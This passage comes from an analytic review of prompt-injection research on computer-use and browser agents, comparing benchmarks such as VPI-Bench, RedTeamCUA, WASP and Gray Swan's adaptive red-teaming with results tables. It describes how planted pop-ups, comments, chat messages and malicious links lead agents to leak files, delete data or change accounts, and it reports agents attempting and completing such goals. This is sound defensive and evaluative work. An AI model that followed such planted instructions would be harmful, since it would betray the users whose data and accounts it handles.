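These rates count a success if any of up to 15 attempts succeeded. Claude's miss rate was 7.0% after the first round of three attempts and 22.2% after all five rounds. Clutter also caused some of the misses. Randomly placed icons produced a miss rate of about 3% for Claude but 23% for GUI-Owl-7B, one of the two models with a 52% rate.

Decoy hits are better evidence that the icons themselves attracted the click. They occurred in about 15% of cases for Claude, 23% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 23–28% for GUI-Owl-7B, while agents almost never clicked on randomly placed icons. A decoy hit does harm beyond the wrong click only if the attacker also controls what the icon does.

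The icons transferred well between models. Yang and colleagues prepared one set using UI-TARS-1.5-7B and another using GUI-Owl-7B, and their miss rates were within about two points of each other on every model in the main comparison. This suggests that the icons exploit a confusion common to many models, while optimised pictures depend more on the details of one model's design.

| | Tailored comment (*MIRAGE*) | Optimised picture (Han and colleagues) | Decoy icons (Yang and colleagues) |
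|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | None | Full copy of the model and agent code | Ability to see its clicks |
| Control of the screen | User-written areas | One picture | Almost anywhere except the target |
| Knowledge of the task | User's request | Typical requests on the site | User's request and the correct target |
| What counts as success | Attacker's action, per screenshot | Click on the attacker's item, per targeted step | Missed target in any of up to 15 attempts |
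| Success rate | 23–30% | 85–96% | 22–52%, leaving out Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Transfer between models | Same comments worked on all five models | 81–94% on close relatives, 5–24% on others | Nearly the same from either source model |

The success rates can't be ranked, because the models, goals and units all differ. The access requirements are easier to compare. Developers of commercial models usually keep their inner workings secret, so an attacker using an optimised picture would have to prepare it on an open model and hope that it also worked on the commercial one. Han and colleagues didn't test transfer to any commercial model, and their results across different designs suggest that it would usually fail. An attacker who writes a comment doesn't need it to transfer, since any model that can read the screen can read the comment.

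## Full-task tests in sandboxed websites and computers

Full-task tests let an attack continue after the agent falls for it, whereas the test software in the 2024 pop-up experiments discarded every click on the attacker's box. Researchers build working copies of websites, give an agent a disposable computer or browser, and check whether it deletes a file or sends one to a stranger. Three benchmarks from 2025 use this design: *VPI-Bench*, *RedTeamCUA* and *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025).

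### The parts of a test case

*VPI-Bench* has 306 cases, and each has four parts. In a typical case:

1. The user asks the agent to buy glasses at the lowest price.
2. The agent visits an imitation of Amazon, which the researchers built from real screenshots.
3. A pop-up on the page tells the agent to find a document containing bank details and use it to complete a form.
4. The agent's computer holds a mock file of bank details, so the researchers can see whether the agent opens it and where the contents go.

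The tests include 79 cases each for imitations of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, 46 for an email client and 23 for Messenger. The attacker's text appears in a pop-up on the first three sites, as an email in the email client and as a chat message in Messenger. After dealing with a pop-up, the agent goes on to the real website, so it can still do the user's task. The tests assume that the attacker knows nothing about the user's request or the agent, and that nobody watches the agent work.

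In 24.5% of the attacks, the goal is to change something without permission, for example by deleting a file or running commands. In another 20.6%, the goal is to leak private data. The remaining 54.9% combine both goals, for example by uploading a file and then deleting the original.

Of the 306 cases, 219 need access to the whole computer. The researchers ran these on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's computer-use framework. They ran the other 87, which need only a browser, on six models in the Browser Use framework, with a Google Drive account in place of local files.

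The published rates are averages over three runs, and three language models judged the results by vote. One of them, GPT-4o, matched human labels almost as often alone as the vote did.

### Attempts and completions by platform

Each cell gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate.

| Model | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole computer (cases)** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 13 | 26 |
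| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0.0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| **Browser only (cases)** | 19 | 19 | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 87.7% | 100% / 84.2% | 94.7% / 49.1% | 66.7% / 60.0% | 45.0% / 40.0% |
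| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 94.7% / 84.2% | 86.7% / 73.3% | 56.7% / 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% / 73.7% | 98.3% / 86.0% | 100% / 87.7% | 63.3% / 53.3% | 50.0% / 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% / 79.0% | 100% / 75.4% | 100% / 82.5% | 80.0% / 70.0% | 56.7% / 41.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, attacks deceive computer-use agents up to 51% of the time and browser agents up to 100%. Each figure is the highest rate on any single platform. The 51% comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Messenger, where it completed the attacker's task in 20 of 39 runs. Across all the computer-use cases, that model completed the attacker's task about 13% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 30%. In the browser framework, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 75% of the time.

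The newer Claude model was much more vulnerable to pop-ups than the older one, but the two did about equally badly on Messenger and email. The Messenger and email figures are noisy because they come from few cases. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempted rate on email had a standard deviation of 14 points across the three runs.

The researchers also tried UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in operating interfaces. It attempted the attacker's task in 79% of cases on Amazon and 70% on Messenger but never completed it, and it was no better at the user's task. In one run, it read a message asking for bank details and wrote that it should check its notes for the account number, but it never opened any notes.

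### Recognising an attack, or just missing it

For the two Claude models with computer access, the researchers sorted the runs into five categories. In three, the agent attempted the attacker's task and completed it, completed part of it, or failed. In the other two, it made no attempt and either recognised the text as an attack or showed no sign of noticing anything wrong. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the finer distinctions from the logs.

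Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the attack in 64.4% of cases on Booking and 66.5% on the BBC site, so most of its resistance there came from identifying the attack. On Booking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no attempt to carry out the attack in 40.6% of cases but recognised it in only 16.7%, so more than half the time that it avoided the attack, it did so without identifying it. Recognition was lower on email, where neither model recognised the attack in as many as 16% of cases, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no attempt in 61.5%. An agent that avoids a malicious email without recognising it may not avoid the next one.

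*VPI-Bench* gives two reasons the Claude agents did so well on the BBC site. Summarising the news requires no personal data or local files, and a pop-up looks out of place on that site. Both reasons are plausible for these agents, but the browser agents had the same summarising task and the same kind of pop-up, and they attempted the attacker's task in 95–100% of cases.

The timing of an attack had no clear effect. The researchers compared attacks that appeared in the agent's first screenshot, such as in the first email in the inbox, with attacks that appeared later, such as in the last email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late attacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones, but with only 39 messaging and email cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. Late attacks often worked, which is important because a real agent will usually have visited several pages before it encounters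 an attack.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task far more often when the user wanted replies to their emails (29 of 30 runs, or 96.7%) than when the user wanted a summary (5 of 30, or 16.7%). The model's 56.7% in the table is the average of these two rates.

The paper attributes the gap to semantic relatedness, meaning that sending someone a file resembles replying to them more than it resembles summarising. Another explanation is that "reply to my emails" is an ambiguous request, because it asks the agent to deal with what the senders want, and one of them wants a document. The agent should still refuse to send a stranger private data, but it has to work out that this sender is different from the others, whereas a summarising agent has no reason to send anything.

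### Was it the picture?

The browser results provide little evidence about the role of vision, because the attacker's words were in the page's HTML as well as on the screen, and Browser Use gives its models page elements as text. DeepSeek-V3 accepts only text, so the attack on it was not visual, yet it attempted the attacker's task in every run on the three pop-up sites.

The computer-use results are better evidence because Anthropic's framework shows the model a rendered screen. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested the same pop-ups on a screenshot agent using Qwen3-VL-8B. Without defences, its first-click rate was 71.8%, so a screenshot alone can start the attack, at least with a small open model.

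Anthropic's safeguards may not explain the gap between the two frameworks, partly because the attacks differed. On the three pop-up sites, the agent was asked in every browser case to fill in a form with information from a Drive file, and in some cases to then edit or delete the file. In 18 of the 60 computer cases on each site, the agent was told to fetch outside instructions or a script and carry them out, which should look more suspicious. A fair test would run the same form-filling cases in both frameworks, with access to the same files, and with the safeguards both on and off.

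### Attacks that fit in a comment box

An outsider usually can't put a pop-up on someone else's site, so *RedTeamCUA* and *WASP* let the attacker write only where ordinary users can.

Liao and colleagues connect a virtual Ubuntu computer to self-hosted copies of a forum, a chat service (RocketChat) and a file-sharing site (ownCloud). The attacker writes a forum comment, a chat message or a shared document. The user wants to install software, change a setting or set up a project, and sends the agent to that page for instructions. Combining nine such requests with 24 attacker goals gives 216 scenarios. Each scenario has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or specific and the attacker can write in plain English or code.

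In the injected text, the attacker first claims that the message is important, then says that the harmful step is necessary for what the user wants, and finally gives genuine instructions for the user's task. Since the attacker can't see the user's request, the researchers assume the attacker has guessed it from the page. They describe this as a high-risk condition. An agent that visits the page for another reason would probably be harder to fool.

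Evtimov and colleagues use copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker can open an issue or write a post, and the agent is logged in as the user or has the login details. The attacker has 21 goals, which include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner, and changing the account's email address. The user's own requests are trivial, such as adding a thumbs-up. Each goal is tested with two user requests on the same site and two ways of writing the attack, for a total of 84 tasks.

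The plain-text version of the attack puts the whole instruction in the post. The link version says that the feature the user wants has moved, and gives a link whose address contains the harmful instruction. This version suits agents that read addresses as text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working from screenshots, went off course in 26.2% of the plain-text attacks and completed 7.1% (3 of 42). It went off course in 81.0% of the link attacks but completed none. The researchers' explanation is that a screenshot may not show the whole address, so the agent fell for the attack but couldn't see what to do next.

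The same model, in some form of Anthropic's computer-use set-up, appears in all three benchmarks.

| | *VPI-Bench* | *RedTeamCUA* | *WASP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text | Pop-ups, emails, chat messages | Forum comments, chat messages, shared files | GitLab issues, Reddit posts |
| Knowledge of the user's request | None | A correct guess | Full, in the main results |
| Judge of completion | Three language models | Script | Script |
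| Repeated runs | Average of three | Success in any of three | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted | 43% | 64% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed | 30% | 43% | 4% |

The attempted rates are fairly close, considering how different the tests are. The completed rates are not.

### Why hijacked agents fail to finish

Across the set-ups in *WASP*, agents deviated from the user's instructions in 17–86% of tasks and completed the attacker's goal in 0–17%. OpenAI's o1, which read the pages as text, had the highest rates on both measures. Among agents that used screenshots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest rates, at 58.3% and 6.0%.

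The researchers labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand to see where attacks broke down. In nearly half the cases, its first action after seeing the text served the attacker. Later it sometimes returned to the user's task. Often it got confused and clicked on irrelevant things, even while its written reasoning was still directed at the attacker's goal. The researchers call this "security by incompetence" in the published abstract.

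Without any attack, o1 completed only 21% of ordinary tasks on the same two sites, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 2%. The Claude agent had to open a browser, type in the address and log in, and it tended to lose track of where the user had told it to start. The low rate at which attacks succeeded against it is therefore weak evidence of how a better agent would respond.

In *RedTeamCUA*, the result depended on how many steps the attack needed. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

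- Attacks that delete or alter files succeeded in 52–60% of cases, depending on the site. Many of these take a single command.
- Attacks that disrupt the computer, for instance by stopping a service or filling the disk, succeeded in 35–44%.
- Attacks that steal a file never succeeded through the forum or the file-sharing site, but succeeded in 26.7% of cases through chat. The agent attempted 50–82% of these thefts.

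Chat was the most dangerous site for nearly every agent. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending someone a file is normal in a chat. It is also easier there. The rates fell when the user's request was more specific, because text on the page then had less influence over what the agent did. This fits the email result in *VPI-Bench*.

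Two comparisons offer evidence on whether screenshots make an agent easier to hijack, but neither settles the question. When Liao and colleagues gave agents accessibility trees instead of screenshots, attack success could fall, but so could success at the user's own task. In *WASP*, GPT-4o deviated from the user's task in 32.1% of cases with a tree alone and 42.9% when it also got a marked screenshot, a difference of only nine tasks out of 84.

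The scripts may also have counted some successful attacks as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that public benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded and the evaluator missed it, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. These were ordinary tasks, and the error rate may be lower for attacks, since a missing file is easier to check than a finished report. But even a small share of missed successes can greatly change a low success rate. If a script missed successes in 10.7% of the runs it marked as failed attacks, a reported success rate of 4% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%.

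### Newer models

If incompetence protects agents, better agents should be easier to exploit until they learn to spot attacks. Liao and colleagues later repeated their 50-task test on newer Claude models and again sorted the outcomes by hand. In this test, the agent has to find the attacker's text by itself.

| Model | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Started but couldn't finish | Run ended abruptly | Detected the attack | Attack succeeded |
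|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 50 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

(The published outcomes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 add up to 47. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate over all 50 tasks would be between 76% and 84%, depending on the four missing ones.)

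Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a 50% attack success rate, but for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly got lost and never detected an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the attacker's text in every task, flagged it in half of them, and did what the attacker wanted in the other half.

These 50 attacks were the most successful against earlier agents, so the percentages don't estimate how Claude Opus 4.6 would do on all 864 cases. The changes from model to model are more informative because the tasks stayed the same.

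More capable agents aren't always easier to hijack, though. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab on their screenshot agent, gives an attack success rate of 16.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 36.6% for the general model Qwen3.7. The new agent is also much better at ordinary desktop tasks, scoring 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified to Qwen3.7's 73.3. These are the developers' own figures, and independent researchers might get different ones.

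Saban found a far lower attack success rate for two leading models of early 2026. He built eight small websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and wrote attacks by hand based on descriptions in earlier papers. The agents received both screenshots and accessibility trees. In 140 attacked multi-step tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never carried out the attacker's goal, which puts the true success rate below about 2.6% for attacks like these. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks even when its system prompt encouraged it to follow notices on the page.

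Saban's preferred explanation is that his wording resembled attacks the models had learned to reject, and that automatically optimised wording would do better. He tested this with a simple automated search that added strings of random tokens to his attacks and kept whatever worked. It failed in all 100 attempts. He acknowledges that the search was weak, with only five tries per attack, but the result does not support his explanation.

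The user's task may matter more. Saban's agents had tasks such as submitting a leave request, and the attacker's text was a distraction from them. In *RedTeamCUA*, the user tells the agent to follow the instructions on a page, and the attacker's step is one of them, so the agent has to judge each step on its merits to reject it. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different models and frameworks, but it is consistent with the gap between replying and summarising.

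When Saban reran part of *VPI-Bench* on the newer models, text inside the page's ordinary content led to an attempt in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 1 in 30 for pop-ups. In most of the five, the agent visited the attacker's address, where a login page stopped it. With only 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Still, the result suggests that improved resistance to pop-ups may not extend to text that looks like part of the page.

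*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tested seven newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 444 cases across the same three kinds of site as Liao's study. It counts an attack as successful if the agent shows an intention to carry it out, so its success rates should be compared with the rates at which agents attempted attacks in other studies.

The same models have also been tested as agents that work through software tools instead of a screen. In tests involving legal documents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 9.5–12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 58–59% of the time against GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 had withstood all of Saban's multi-step attacks. For the newer Claude Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes an attack success rate of 2.0% within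 fifteen attempts, from a different kind of test.

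## Developers' tests with attackers who adapt

Most of the studies so far used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can rewrite a comment or pop-up that fails and try again. Some AI developers therefore test their agents against attackers who adapt.

Anthropic publishes much more of this evidence than other developers, mainly in system cards, the documents describing its tests of each new model. Most of the figures below are therefore about its Claude models.

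### How an adaptive test runs

A scenario for the kettle-buying agent might combine the user's request, a copy of the shop's site, a place on a page where the attacker can write, and a goal such as obtaining the user's address. One attempt goes like this:

1. The attacker writes some text and puts it on the page.
2. The agent works on the user's task and comes across the text.
3. A program checks whether the attacker got the address.
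4. The attacker looks at what happened and writes a new version.

The cycle repeats up to a limit, such as 200 attempts per scenario in Anthropic's computer-use tests. The attacker in those tests is Shade, a program made by the security company Gray Swan. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and insights from human testers. In other tests the attackers are people, either professional red-teamers, who break systems to find their weaknesses, or contestants competing for prizes.

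Anthropic reports both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. With 14 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, the first is out of 2,800 attempts and the second is out of 14 scenarios. Some cards label these scores "1 attempt" and "200 attempts". The "1 attempt" score appears to cover all attempts, not just the attacker's first, because the 7.14% that one card gives under that label for Claude Opus 4.8 reappears in a later card as the share of all attempts that succeeded.

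Most tests run both with and without safeguards. The safeguards are mainly probes, which check what the agent has just read for signs of an injection. In the browser, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. Results with safeguards are closer to what customers get, since tests without them measure only the model.

### Why Anthropic gives the attacker so many tries

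Anthropic's main argument for these tests is that a model can do well against a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Its models also score so well on most public benchmarks that the scores no longer distinguish one release from the next. Anthropic calls its set-up a "deliberately permissive threat model" because the attacker can practise on the exact scenarios in the test and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and every failed attempt increases the risk that someone notices.

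The point about detection is weaker for text on a public page. Anthropic notes that a single planted text can compromise any agent that processes it. If 200 users' agents visit the page, the attacker gets 200 tries without targeting any one user repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read a text that works 0.5% of the time, it hijacks about 50 of them. If anyone can buy the agent, the attacker can also test the attack on their own copy first.

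Some of these tests are also less adaptive than the name suggests. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the new ones. For the browser tests since May 2026, red-teamers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic replayed them against later models. Those results show how well attacks developed against an older model work on a newer one. An attacker who could revise the text while testing it on the new model might do better.

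### Results for computer use

VentureBeat cited the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in reporting that a single prompt injection attempt on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

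The other figures in the table come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July), and from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September). Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. All the results are for models that wrote out their reasoning before acting, which Anthropic calls extended thinking.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
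|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | – | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.46% | 1 of 14 | 0.61% | 2 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

Resistance didn't improve with every release. Attempts succeeded about fifteen times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an injection less often and disrupts legitimate tasks less. After resistance also fell in the coding tests, Anthropic called the new model a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms. That could well be true, but the attack success rates can't confirm it. An agent that refused to read anything would score 0%, because the rates don't measure false alarms or disrupted tasks.

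The safeguards did little against a persistent attacker in these tests. The Opus 4.8 card covers four models, each with and without thinking. The number of broken scenarios was higher with the safeguards on in five of these eight configurations and unchanged in the other three. Safeguards presumably don't make an agent easier to hijack, and Anthropic attributes the increase for Opus 4.8 to a scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Still, the table gives little evidence that the safeguards fully protected any scenario. They did reduce the share of successful attempts on the most vulnerable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12.0% to 6.2%.

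With only 14 scenarios, one scenario changes the score by 7.1 percentage points. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a model broken in 1 of 14 could be vulnerable in as many as a third of such situations. The ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also depends on whether the score counts attempts or scenarios. In the September tests, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Anthropic treats the difference as noise.

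### Why 200 attempts don't break everything

The results for Opus 4.6 show that attempts are far from independent. If every attempt in every scenario had the same 17.8% chance, the success rate within k attempts would be 1 − 0.822ᵏ:

| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% |
| 8 | 79.2% |
| 24 | 99.1% |
| 200 | Almost exactly 100% |

The attacker would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which is consistent with the attacker succeeding in 11 of 14 scenarios and failing every time in the other three. After 200 failures, the chance of success per attempt in each of those three is probably below 1.5%, and it may be zero. If those three contributed no successes, the average success rate per attempt in the other 11 was about 23%.

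Successful attacks on Opus 4.8 were clustered in the same way. Of 2,800 attempts, 200 succeeded (7.14%), all in half the scenarios. For Opus 5, about 15 successes came from a single scenario.

So an average rate per attempt may describe hardly any real situation. Some combinations of task, page and goal are dangerous and others are nearly safe, as the email tests in *VPI-Bench* also suggested. Anthropic's cards don't describe the 14 scenarios, so outsiders can't tell why attacks failed in some of them.

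### Results in the browser

Anthropic has changed its browser test several times. In the late 2025 version, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards of the time, and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic used about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each result, so 1.4% is roughly 31 to 45 successful attacks. With the improved safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well (1.9%), though it was clearly weaker without them (13.8%).

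By May 2026, attacks in the previous automated test had a success rate near zero against Opus 4.8. Anthropic then worked with professional red-teamers to find new attacks on more complex sites, and kept 129 environments for a new test, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, and at least one attempt succeeded in 81 environments.

| Model and test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Environments broken, with safeguards |
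|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, July 2026 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, September 2026 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

In the July and September rows, "safeguards" means auto mode. Extended thinking doesn't always help, since only 17.8% of attack attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without it.

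The July result prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Judging by the table, auto mode contributed more to that result than Opus 5 did. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was about as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8, but it also scored 0% with auto mode. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.8 with auto mode, attacks succeeded in only one of 129 environments.

Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that the red-teamers could revise their attacks against auto mode. They had developed them on Opus 4.7, so the 0% shows that auto mode stops strong attacks aimed at an older target. That is useful because many real attackers will reuse text that worked before, but it doesn't show how well auto mode would resist someone who had practised on it. Sampling error matters less, because if the environments were a random sample, no breaks in 129 would mean that fewer than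 about 2.3% of similar ones would break within ten attempts.

Fable 5.1's results also show how one safeguard can interfere with another. When Anthropic's classifiers block a request related to hacking or biology, the task can switch to an older model. Anthropic reports that this happened in about 16% of attempts in the browser test, and that those attempts included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By those figures, attacks worked in about 12% of the attempts that switched to an older model and 0.9% of the rest. The older models may not explain the whole gap, because attacks that look like hacking may be more likely to trigger the switch and also harder to resist. But 20 of the 21 worked on Opus 4.8, which had done badly in May.

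### The Gray Swan benchmark

To compare models from different companies, testers need to run the same attacks on all of them. Gray Swan built a benchmark for this with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers. It builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff of the UK institute, CAISI, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. NIST, the US standards agency, says such competitions help show how secure AI systems are under attack.

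*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack AI agents without the users noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model was vulnerable to some of them.

The version of the benchmark in the Opus 5 card has 28 new scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical computer use. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments. Gray Swan's contestants found working attacks, and the benchmark includes 1,130 that transferred well between models. In September the benchmark grew to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

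| Model | Developer | July, 28 scenarios | September, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | – |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | – |
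| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | – |

Most of the other companies' models in the September test scored between 24% and 53%. In July, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed 38% of the time. Sol's figure was 20.0%, which is another sign that successes are concentrated in certain scenarios.

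Because the attacks are fixed, the 15-attempt score presumably describes an attacker who tries proven texts from a library without rewriting them. Models that the contestants targeted tend to do worse, because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic flagged Gemini 3.1 Pro's July result as not comparable for this reason, and in September it left out the targeted models.

Differences in safeguards probably don't explain Claude's lead. The Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection, while the other companies' models ran in the form sold to the public, which may have included such protections. A more serious worry is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all took part in the competition, and any of them could have trained later models on attacks like those the competition produced. Anthropic doesn't address this in its account of the benchmark.

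A one-week contest in 2026 tested each model more directly. Gray Swan hid the models' identities, and participants attacked Opus 4.8 and competing models live in 12 scenarios, four of them in a browser. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 but more resistant than comparable models from other companies. The comparison across companies supports the benchmark's ranking of them, since contestants could adapt their attacks to Claude too.

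The overall score can understate the risk to a screenshot agent. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in graphical computer use, where its 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 has a similar weakness, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly because of its results in graphical computer use.

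Gray Swan's previous benchmark, which covered only tool use, shows how quickly such tests become outdated. In late 2025, its attacks had a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate for some competing models reached 92%. By May 2026, the rate for Opus 4.8 after a hundred attempts was 9.6%, and Anthropic soon stopped using the test. Part of that drop may come from a change in which attacks were counted, because Anthropic's earlier reports also included attacks by the user.

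### What other developers publish

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026:

- Anthropic published results for Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and the browser, with rates for repeated attempts in several of them.
- OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. It didn't show how the rate rises with more attempts.
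- Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.
- Meta had results for its open Llama models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, also without repeated attempts.

By this account, only Anthropic gave a success rate for an agent operating a graphical interface. The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship, so it can't show whether OpenAI has disclosed more for that model. A missing score doesn't mean that a model is weak or that its developer didn't test it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result of any non-Claude model in Gray Swan's September test.

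Developers have some reason not to publish how often attacks on their models succeed. The detailed figures for Opus 4.8 led to a VentureBeat article about an Anthropic browser agent that was hijacked 31% of the time. Journalists have no such figure to quote when a company doesn't publish one. As a result, most public evidence on adaptive attacks is about the models that seem to resist them best.

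### One model, several scores

Anthropic chooses which of these tests to run and publish, although Gray Swan supplies many of the attacks and scores the shared benchmark. The July and September cards both include Opus 5, so comparing them gives a rough check on how stable the results are.

| Test of Opus 5 without prompt-injection safeguards | July | September | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks; some requests go to an older model |
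| Computer use with thinking, per attempt | 0.54% | 0.18% | Some requests may go to an older model |
| Computer use without thinking, per attempt | 0.39% | 3.57% | Corrected an error |
| Coding with thinking, per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% | Most requests go to an older model |
| Coding with thinking, stronger attacker, per attempt | – | 90.93% | New version of Shade |

Gray Swan, which made the error, found that thinking had been left on for the Claude 5 models in runs labelled "without thinking". With thinking off, attacks succeeded in four of the 14 computer-use scenarios instead of one. Thinking therefore seems to make Opus 5 much more resistant to attack on a graphical interface, an effect the July card did not show. Anthropic published the correction prominently, so anyone can see the mistake, which counts in favour of its disclosures.

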